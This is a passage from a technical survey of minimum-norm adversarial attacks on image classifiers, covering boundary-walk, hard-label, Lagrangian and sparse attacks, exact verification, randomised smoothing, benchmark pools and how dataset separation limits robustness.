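On the toy classifier, bisection towards the black image ends at (0.108, 0.108, 0.269), which is 0.265 from the original. The nearest boundary point to the original is (0.067, 0.067, 0.433), 0.174 away from there along the plane. With a step limit of 0.2, one move reaches it, and the distance from the original drops to the minimum of 0.2. With a limit of 0.05, the walk takes four moves. If the boundary is curved, the attack needs a new plane after each move, and the step limit keeps it from moving too far along the old one.

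The largest reported gain was on the Madry MNIST network, where the median ℓ2 distance fell from 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack to 1.15. Two other groups measured the same attacks on this network with different budgets and settings.

| Attack, median ℓ2 distance | Rony, Hafemann and colleagues | Brendel and colleagues | Pintor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.11 | 3.24 | 4.22 |
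| Decoupled Direction and Norm | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| Brendel and colleagues' boundary walk | – | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | – | – | 1.23 |

The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack vary most across the studies. It did best when Rony, Hafemann and colleagues allowed it up to 90,000 steps per image, and worst when Pintor and colleagues limited it to about 1,000 queries. Compared with the best result for Carlini and Wagner's attack, the boundary walk shortened the median distance by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2.8. Brendel and colleagues also found a large gain, from 2.78 to 1.62, on an MNIST network with a provable defence against small ℓ∞ changes. The gains were small elsewhere, from 1.09 to 1.07 on a distilled MNIST network, from 0.75 to 0.72 on a robust CIFAR-10 network and from 0.14 to 0.13 on an ordinary ImageNet network. Brendel and colleagues argue that attacks which cross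 regions far from the boundary can get stuck on masked gradients, which would explain why their method helped most on the two MNIST networks with strong defences.

The boundary walk also converges quickly. Pintor and colleagues found that it came within 10% of its final distance on the Madry network after 24 queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took 799. But each move requires solving a small optimisation problem, so each query is slower. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a query took about 62 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 30 for Fast Minimum-Norm.

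The two groups disagree about how much tuning the method needs. Brendel and colleagues report that in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, changing the step limit a hundredfold in either direction changed the results by less than 15%. In ℓ1 on the Madry network, Pintor and colleagues got a median perturbation size of 5.8 when they chose settings for each image and 49.8 when they used one setting for all. They also started from a random image of another class rather than the nearest one, which may have worsened their results. Rony, Granger and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because its official code kept crashing.

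### Walking along the boundary with answers only

The gradient version developed from the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018 for attackers who see only the classifier's predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and tries small random steps, rejecting any that restore the original label, so the image drifts towards the original while staying misclassified. The attack needs neither gradients nor logits, so gradient masking can't stop it, but most random steps in thousands of dimensions make little progress. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe it as pioneering but extremely inefficient.

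HopSkipJumpAttack improved on this by using random queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. SignOpt treats the distance to the boundary as a function of direction alone. It measures this distance by bisection, then tests about 200 small random turns. For each turn, one query at the current distance shows whether the boundary is closer or farther away in the new direction. SignOpt adds up the turns that shorten the distance and subtracts the others to get the next direction.

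The search is simpler in ℓ∞ because the best perturbations often change every value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each value. The RayS attack starts by raising every value. It then flips the signs of the changes in one half of the image, then in the other half, then in each quarter and so on, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. ADBA, a later version, saves queries by comparing two flips directly instead of measuring the exact distance for each.

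Liu and colleagues tried to explain why such searches work and how to speed them up. They prove that enough random sign patterns will include one that points roughly along the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, their formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns for an even chance that one has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the gradient (the paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200). The bound is very loose. When the gradient is spread over many pixels, a normal approximation gives about 50 million patterns, still far too many to query. RayS does better because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign, so one flip can correct a whole block.

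Flipping a block with mixed signs loses that advantage because the gains and losses cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a pattern based on the image's frequencies, which requires no queries, and flip regions that follow this pattern instead of equal blocks. They report higher success rates than earlier answer-only attacks, especially with few queries. Their attack is formally bounded because it stops once the perturbation fits a preset budget, but it meets that budget by repeatedly reducing the distance to the boundary.

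### Weights that adjust themselves

A third group of attacks keeps the weighted sum of distance and loss but doesn't restart the search for each weight. The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for minimising one quantity while keeping another below a limit, updates the weight from the amount by which the current point misses the limit. In the standard method, the weight changes only after the inner search has nearly converged, which Rony, Granger and colleagues found too slow. Their attack, ALMA, updates both at every step:

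1. Measure the true class's lead over the best other class, and divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.
2. Raise the weight if the lead is positive and lower it if the lead is negative.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the distance plus the weighted penalty, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The division in step 1 makes the result independent of the scale of the logits, so the trick that protected distilled networks has no effect. The slope of the penalty curve becomes the new weight. With the attack's starting values, a lead of 0.5 gives a slope of 2.1, and a deficit of 0.5 gives 0.44. Using these slopes directly makes the weight spike, so ALMA blends each one with the previous weight. In runs of 1,000 steps, the new value makes up a tenth of the blend. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

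The next table gives median ℓ2 distances, averaged over three networks per dataset. The last column is the number of forward passes per image on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.40 | 0.57 | 67,479 |
| Decoupled Direction and Norm | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 0.41 | 0.35 | 18,010 |
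| ALMA | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| APGD with a binary search over the budget | 0.38 | 0.34 | 6,096 |

A bounded attack with a search over the budget therefore did as well as any minimum-norm attack, but took about six times as much computation as ALMA. ALMA was more dependable than most attacks. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on every image in ℓ1 and ℓ2, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 3% of the images for one defended MNIST network. ALMA also works with other differentiable measures of distance, including some designed to match human vision. It is weakest in ℓ1 on large images. On ImageNet, its median ℓ1 distance was 12.1, compared with 7.6 for Fast Minimum-Norm, although Fast Minimum-Norm failed on 6% of the images.

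*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) arrives at a similar method by treating the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation to minimise a weighted sum of its size and a loss. The other raises the weight on the loss while the network still classifies the input correctly and lowers it once the network misclassifies it. Both players move at each of 500 steps, and the attack then refines the best perturbation for another 500.

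Because gradient descent handles ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ badly, the proximal version of the attack (PDPGD) takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then reduces the norm with an exact formula. In ℓ1, the formula moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, the perturbation (0.05, 0.2, −0.3) becomes (0, 0.1, −0.2). In ℓ0, it sets changes smaller than a threshold to zero and keeps the rest, so a threshold of 0.1 gives (0, 0.2, −0.3).

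Matyasko and Chau report better results than earlier attacks in all four norms. For ℓ0, however, Scionis and colleagues later replaced the deletion rule with a smoother one to get sparser perturbations, and *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) classes Matyasko and Chau's attack among those that are fast but find perturbations far from the minimum.

### Changing as few values as possible

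Fast Minimum-Norm handles ℓ0 by keeping only the largest changes, as many as its current radius allows. σ-zero replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation,

x₁²/(x₁² + σ) + … + xₙ²/(xₙ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Unlike the true count, the sum has a useful gradient. It pulls a change of 0.02 towards zero about 280 times as strongly as a change of 0.3, so it removes small changes and barely affects large ones.

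The attack minimises this sum, divided by n, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the network is right and zero once it is wrong. The divided sum never exceeds 1, so the attack doesn't need a tuned weight to balance the two terms. After each gradient step, the attack sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises when the network is wrong, which makes the perturbation sparser, and falls when the network is right.

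A run of σ-zero takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes and can start from the original image. Cinà, Villani and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 networks, using the same settings throughout, and report that it changed fewer values, succeeded more often and ran faster. They count each colour value separately, so their distances aren't comparable with pixel counts such as SparseFool's. σ-zero isn't guaranteed to find the true ℓ0 minimum. Scionis and colleagues divided 4,000 passes among attacks and, for ℓ0, gave σ-zero 3,200 of them.

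### Concentrated changes in ℓ1

Attacks that minimise ℓ1 also tend to make a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether these large changes are necessary. They fixed the ℓ1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any single value. They modified Fast Minimum-Norm, the ℓ1 version of APGD, and SLIDE (another variant of projected gradient descent) to obey both limits throughout the search. They tested each attack on six combinations of dataset and ordinary network, for 18 settings in total.

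In every setting, some cap of at most 32 brightness levels preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The tightest such cap ranged from 2 to 32 levels. At that cap, the median setting kept 97% of its original success rate and reduced the largest change by 80%. The effective number of changed values, defined as the squared ℓ1 size divided by the squared ℓ2 size, nearly tripled. This measure gives smaller changes less weight, so for the perturbation (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) it is 0.25 / 0.09, or about 2.8, rather than 3. With APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4 levels lowered the success rate from 89% to 85%.

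The cap has to be applied during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation to the same limit lowered the attack's success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than capping it during the search, because the attack could not compensate by changing other pixels. The effect of a cap varied more among networks trained to resist attacks, and no single cap suited all attacks and networks.

These are success rates at a fixed budget, so they don't show that a cap leaves the minimum ℓ1 distance unchanged. On the toy classifier, that distance is 0.3. An attacker can still achieve it with a cap of 0.15 by lowering the first two pixels equally. With a cap of 0.12, all three pixels have to change and the distance rises to 0.36. At a budget of 0.4, the attacker can succeed under either cap, so the success rate would not reveal this increase.

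A cap of 4 levels raised APGD's success rate against an ImageNet vision transformer from 63.5% to 67.3%. A cap only rules out perturbations, so it can't make the best possible attack stronger, and Shirian and colleagues attribute the increase to the limits of the search. Without the cap, APGD had missed successful perturbations within its budget.

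## How close the measured distance is to the true minimum

Attacks can only overestimate the minimum distance, which can make a network look more robust than it is. The size of the error depends on both the attack and the network, so it can also distort comparisons.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their Network in Network model further on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. During this training, they measured the average distance with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and divided each result by the original network's value. The DeepFool measurements showed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign measurements did not show this loss and overstated the effect of the training.

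### Masked gradients

Gradient masking can cause much larger errors. Suppose the toy classifier from the first section rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing its logits. Small pixel changes then usually leave the logits unchanged, so the gradient is zero at almost every image and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Yet the true ℓ∞ minimum distance rises only from 0.12 to 0.15, because lowering all three pixels by slightly more than 0.15 lowers each rounded value by 0.2, which turns A's lead of 0.6 into a deficit of 0.4.

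When a step's output is close to its input, as with rounding here, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest keeping the step in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. In the example, this restores the gradient (2, 2, 1), and the attack works again. They also describe several results that suggest an attack has missed nearby misclassifications.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
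| An attack without gradients finds smaller perturbations than a gradient attack | The gradient attacker has the same information and more |
| Random noise succeeds at a smaller size than the attack | The attack missed a misclassification that blind guessing found |
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could have taken the same step |
| Doubling the number of steps improves the result | The search had not finished |
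| The median ℓ2 distance on MNIST is above 9 | The median distance to the most similar digit with another label is less than 9 |

They recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient attack can do better on average and still fail on images where a cruder attack succeeds.

### Success on every image

Since an unbounded attack should reach 100% success, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead of the success rate. They also recommend extending the robustness curve until it reaches zero, to check that the attack succeeded on every image.

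When an attack fails on some images, the average distance over its successes can be misleading. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.1 and 0.2 on two images and nothing on a third. The average over its successes is 0.15. If a longer run finds a distance of 0.9 on the third image, the average rises to 0.4, although the attack has improved. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, warn of this effect in their own plots. The median avoids the problem if failures count as infinite distances and the attack succeeds on more than half the images.

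An attack can pass this check and still be very inaccurate. Marro and Lombardi computed the true minimum distances for small CIFAR-10 networks. Uniform random noise eventually fooled these networks in 99.99% of cases, but at an average ℓ∞ distance about 13 times the minimum.

### Exact search

Proving that the minimum distance is at least some value requires ruling out every smaller perturbation. This is possible for a ReLU network because each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we fix which neurons do which, the network is linear, and finding the smallest perturbation in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The difficulty is that a network with 72 neurons has up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations of neuron states.

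*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives all the combinations to a solver as a single problem. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem linear and gives a lower bound on the distance. It then fixes the a variables to 0 or 1, one at a time, and discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation found so far.

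A neuron needs no binary variable in the solver if its input keeps the same sign throughout the search region. More neurons meet this condition in a small region, so small regions are much easier to search. The unbounded problem is therefore harder than the bounded one, because the size of the region isn't known in advance. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that exact ℓ1 minimum distances were manageable only for its smaller MNIST networks. Marro and Lombardi sped up their solver by first running ordinary attacks to get an upper limit on the distance.

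No known method is fast on every network. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network misclassifies some point within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so it is as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient general algorithm. This is because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If black pixels stand for "false" (0) and white pixels for "true" (1), then "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1), and "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). A few more neurons can turn grey pixels into black or white ones.

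Suppose such a network outputs "yes" when its formula is true and "no" otherwise, and it outputs "no" for the all-black image. An attack on that image can succeed only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is an NP-complete problem. So even determining whether a network ever outputs a second class can be intractable. The guarantee of 100% success is still useful in practice because an attacker usually has an image that the network classifies differently. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so the problem may be easier for trained networks.

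### Measured gaps

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used exact search to test Carlini and Wagner's attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. Their solver, Reluplex, either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. They started with the interval between zero and the distance the attack had found, and halved it repeatedly until it was shorter than 0.001. Their MNIST network had 24 neurons in each layer, fewer than 100 in total, and was 97% accurate. They attacked ten images with each of the nine wrong classes as the target, then repeated this on a version of the network trained on adversarial examples. The distances in the table are averages over the searches that finished.

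| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack distance | Minimum distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack distance. An image with a large gap for one target class often had large gaps for others too. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution fixed this, but random steps made little difference, so restarting from random points would not have helped much.

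Thirty-five of the ℓ∞ searches finished on both networks. Across these, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the distances by about the same percentage on both networks, so its estimate of the improvement was almost correct. The increase in the average minimum distance is proven for these images, so no future attack can overturn it. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, training reduced the minimum distance, by an average of 12.8%.

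Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison in ℓ∞, using about 2,250 images and nine small networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven attacks on each image and kept the shortest distance. The table shows how far the average distance was above the true minimum. It leaves out one attack that is nearly identical to projected gradient descent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
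| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel and colleagues' boundary walk | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |

The boundary walk's result on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on its settings. Taking 5,000 very small steps gave the 509%, while 200 larger steps gave 51%. On MNIST, though, it was the most valuable attack in the pool, and removing it raised the combined error from 4.1% to 6.8%. Attacks that fail on different images are more useful together than one would expect from their individual averages.

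For all six network designs, the pool's error was larger on the adversarially trained version than on the ordinary one. In the most extreme case, it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%, which would make the benefit of adversarial training look about 4% larger than it was. A straight-line fit to the pool's distances still explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances on average, so it could correct most of the error.

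Marro and Lombardi suggest using this to screen inputs, by attacking each one as it arrives and flagging it if the distance found is at most ε. If the attack is exact, this catches every adversarial example within ε of its original, because the original is itself an image within ε that the classifier labels differently.

These results come from networks with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, whereas ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 32% to 56% accurate. The solver failed to confirm the minimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the averages exclude these images. If the attacks did worse on them, the true gaps are larger.

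Developers of exact and approximate verification tools now compare them in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final test sets. These tools check whether a property holds throughout a given region, so finding the minimum distance takes several checks per image.

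### Faster lower bounds

Leaving out the branching makes verification much faster but gives a looser bound. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 2. If its switch a can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints allow an output of up to 2/3 when the input is 0, although a real ReLU would output 0. The relaxed problem therefore includes behaviour that the network can't produce. If this larger set contains no misclassification within some distance, the real network has none within that distance either.

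*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared lower bounds of this kind with the distances found by projected gradient descent, using ten images for each MNIST network. The attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained to make robustness easier to prove. On small networks where the exact minimum is known, the attack distance was usually much closer to it than the lower bound was, which suggests that the lower bound accounts for most of a gap this large.

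The bound s/L from the second section, known as a Lipschitz bound, is simpler still. Here s is the original class's lead and L is the most that lead can change per unit of distance. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a valid L, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. But this assumes the worst stretch in each layer lines up with the worst stretch in the next, which rarely happens.

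For example, a network with one input x might have a lead of 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. Each of its two layers can stretch a vector by up to √2, so L = 2 and the bound at x = 0 is 0.5, half the true distance of 1. The bound can fall further below the true distance with each added layer. Some methods get a better bound by using a limit on the slope that only has to hold in a small region around the image.

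### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box, but it gives a bound for a modified classifier. This classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the network's most common answer. If the network answers A on a share p > ½ of all possible noisy copies, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

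R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, so perturbing the image by r moves the whole cloud by r. Class A's share of the cloud falls most if A occupies exactly one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. If A's initial share is p, this boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, and after the move A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ). Any other arrangement of the classes leaves A with at least this share, so A's share stays above one half as long as ‖r‖₂ is less than R.

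The formula is exact for the toy classifier because its boundary is flat. With σ = 0.1, A's lead on the noisy copies averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lead is positive with probability Φ(2), about 97.7%, so R = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is the true ℓ2 distance. When the boundary is curved, R is usually smaller than the smoothed classifier's minimum distance.

In practice, one has to estimate p from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as A, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95 at that sample size and confidence level. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify. The certificate also does not cover the original network, whose boundary may be much closer to the image.

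Like exact search, these methods give a bound only for the images they are applied to. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that, unlike proofs in cryptography, such proofs don't cover new images.

### The best distance over a pool

For large networks, researchers usually compare an attack's distance on each image with the shortest distance found by any attack in a pool. Suppose one attack finds distances of 0.1 and 0.5 on two images, and another finds 0.5 and 0.1. Each attack averages 0.3, but the shortest distances average 0.1. Taking the lower of the two robustness curves would hide this difference, because at a budget of 0.2 each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, while the two together leave 0%.

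*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits known attacks into parts, such as the loss, the optimiser and the use of random restarts, and recombines them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. It scores each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the lowest curve the whole set achieved. Across seven datasets, the ranking depended heavily on the data, the norm and whether the network had adversarial training, so a result on one kind of network is a poor guide to the best attack on another.

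AttackBench measures a similar area with its Attack Optimality Index. Using the shortest distance per image, it draws the pool's robustness curve, called the frontier, up to the budget ε_min at which it reaches zero. As Scionis and colleagues define it, the index for one attack on one network is

AOI = (S − area under the attack's curve) / (S − area under the frontier),

where S is the clean accuracy times ε_min, the area left by an attack that never succeeds. An attack that finds nothing scores 0, and one that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. The overall score is the average over several networks.

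If the pool's distances for the five images from the first section are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, then ε_min is 0.9, S is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the area under the frontier is the average distance, 0.34. An attack whose perturbations are all 10% too long has an area of 0.356, since any distance above 0.9 counts as 0.9. Its score is (0.72 − 0.356)/(0.72 − 0.34), or 96%. If the largest distance were 9 instead of 0.9, the same attack would score 99.7%. An attack can therefore score 99% even when its distances are more than 1% above the best known, especially if a few images have unusually large distances.

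*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench's results for 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The benchmark counts every forward and backward pass, gives all attacks the same limit, and keeps the best perturbation found during the run. σ-zero, Decoupled Direction and Norm, PDPGD and APGD performed most consistently.

The choice of software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some implementations also crashed or mishandled class labels. A researcher who used the weaker version could easily conclude that a network was robust when the library was at fault.

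### AutoAttack and minimum-norm ensembles

The most widely used pool is AutoAttack, which RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses to measure robust accuracy. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of APGD with different losses, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. It tests a single budget and returns no minimum distances. The number of passes depends on the network, because AutoAttack skips the remaining attacks on an image once one has succeeded. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it ranged from under 200 per image to more than 7,000.

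Scionis and colleagues built an alternative from seven families of minimum-norm attacks: APGD_min, Fast Minimum-Norm, ALMA, Decoupled Direction and Norm, σ-zero, PDPGD and a variant of PDPGD for ℓ2. They also included restarts from random points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. An algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it adds a new run or extends one it has already chosen, whichever raises the average index most per extra pass. They used 17 robust networks to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images per network.

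On the 13 test networks, the combinations with 12,000 passes scored an average of 98.9% in ℓ1 and 99.6% in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The scores for the two groups of networks differed by at most 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new networks. The comparison with AutoAttack depends on whether one looks at the whole curve or only at AutoAttack's standard budget.

| Result at 12,000 passes | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
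|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with an index at least as high as AutoAttack's | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Networks with robust accuracy at least as low at the standard budget | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average difference in robust accuracy at that budget | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The advantage in ℓ2 is clear on both measures. 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 networks. On one ImageNet network, the 12,000-pass combination reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its standard budget.

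The index also favours the new combinations somewhat. The frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as these combinations, so a smaller perturbation that only AutoAttack finds doesn't lower it. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between points at ten budgets. Where the true curve bends upwards, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker. In ℓ∞, many scores differ by less than 0.3 points, so even a small bias could change the count.

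Adding a stronger attack to the pool would lower the frontier and could reduce every other attack's score. A score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool, which contains only gradient attacks, can't properly test networks with masked gradients. If every attack in a pool stalled at the same flat gradients, the best of them would still score 100%, no matter how close the nearest misclassified input was.

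## How much robustness the data allow

Even an attack that found the exact minimum distance for every image would not show how large another classifier could make that distance. The limit depends partly on the images themselves. If pictures of two different things look nearly alike, any classifier that gets both right has to change its answer somewhere in the short gap between them.

### The half-distance bound

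Suppose image x shows a 3, image z shows an 8, and they lie a distance D apart. The image halfway between them is D/2 from each. A classifier gives this image only one label, which must differ from the true class of x, of z, or of both. No classifier can therefore keep the correct label around both x and z out to a radius of D/2 or more. The argument works in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It uses the corrupted-instance definition from the second section, under which any label other than the original image's true class is an error.

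Other points on the line give a slightly stronger result. If the classifier gets x and z right, their minimum distances add up to at most D, since otherwise the classifier would have to give some point between them both labels. With D = 9, the distances could be 4.5 each, or 8 and 1, but not 5 each.

An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey, so robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed the share of the most common class, which a classifier can achieve by always predicting that class. Carlini and colleagues observe that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, though people can often still read MNIST digits under noise of 0.3.

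In ℓ2, real images give a tighter limit than the grey image, which can be as far as 14 from an MNIST image. At least half of all MNIST digits lie less than 9 from a digit with another label, so a median attack distance above 9 is suspicious. Half that distance, 4.5, is not a valid limit for the whole dataset, because many digits can share the same neighbour. If one 7 is the nearest digit with another label to three 3s, a classifier can label the whole neighbourhood "3" and misclassify only the 7. The 3s can then have attack distances of 9 or more.

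### Counting conflicts

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extends the half-distance bound to an upper limit on robustness for a whole dataset with two classes. Two images conflict at a budget ε if they have different labels and lie at most 2ε apart. The smallest possible number of errors equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen so that no two pairs share an image. Any classifier makes at least one error on each of these pairs, and by a classical theorem about matchings, no further errors are necessary. In the example with the 7, all three conflicts involve the same image, so the best classifier makes one error in four.

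They applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. In ℓ∞, the classes were so far apart that the ceiling on robustness was uninteresting. In ℓ2, the best possible classifier could withstand much larger budgets on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST before it did no better than guessing. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST, so the failure on CIFAR-10 came from the training rather than the images.

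With more than two classes, a classifier can sometimes be more robust if it randomises its answers. Suppose three images come from three different classes, and each pair has a point within ε of both images, but no point is within ε of all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the images. A randomised classifier can toss a coin between the two possible classes wherever two neighbourhoods overlap. This gives every image an even chance of being classified correctly under attack, which raises the expected robust accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2. Dai, Ding and colleagues find the best probabilities with a linear program in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023). They found that randomising made little difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at small values of ε.

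They compared these ceilings with the best networks whose robustness had been proved.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Lowest error the images allow | Error of the best certified network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The comparison is a little unfair because the ceiling assumes a classifier built with full knowledge of the images, whereas a network must classify new ones. But adversarial training also did poorly on its training images. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), its error was never much below 60% at a perturbation budget where a classifier could in principle have had almost none. Random guessing among three classes gives an error of 67%.

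### Separation of real datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images with different labels are in ℓ∞ distance. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Closest training pair | Half that distance | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
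| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

In every row, half the smallest distance exceeds the budget, so no two training images conflict. This remains true on MNIST at 0.3, another common budget, but not at 0.4.

Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, the altered picture is still within r of the original and more than r from every picture of another class, so the classifier still answers "cat". If CIFAR-10's training images were the only possible images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

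This result bears on an earlier argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. Their theoretical example uses two overlapping classes and an attacker strong enough to move the average member of one class onto the average member of the other. Yang and colleagues reply that image classes don't overlap like this and that the perturbations usually allowed are far smaller.

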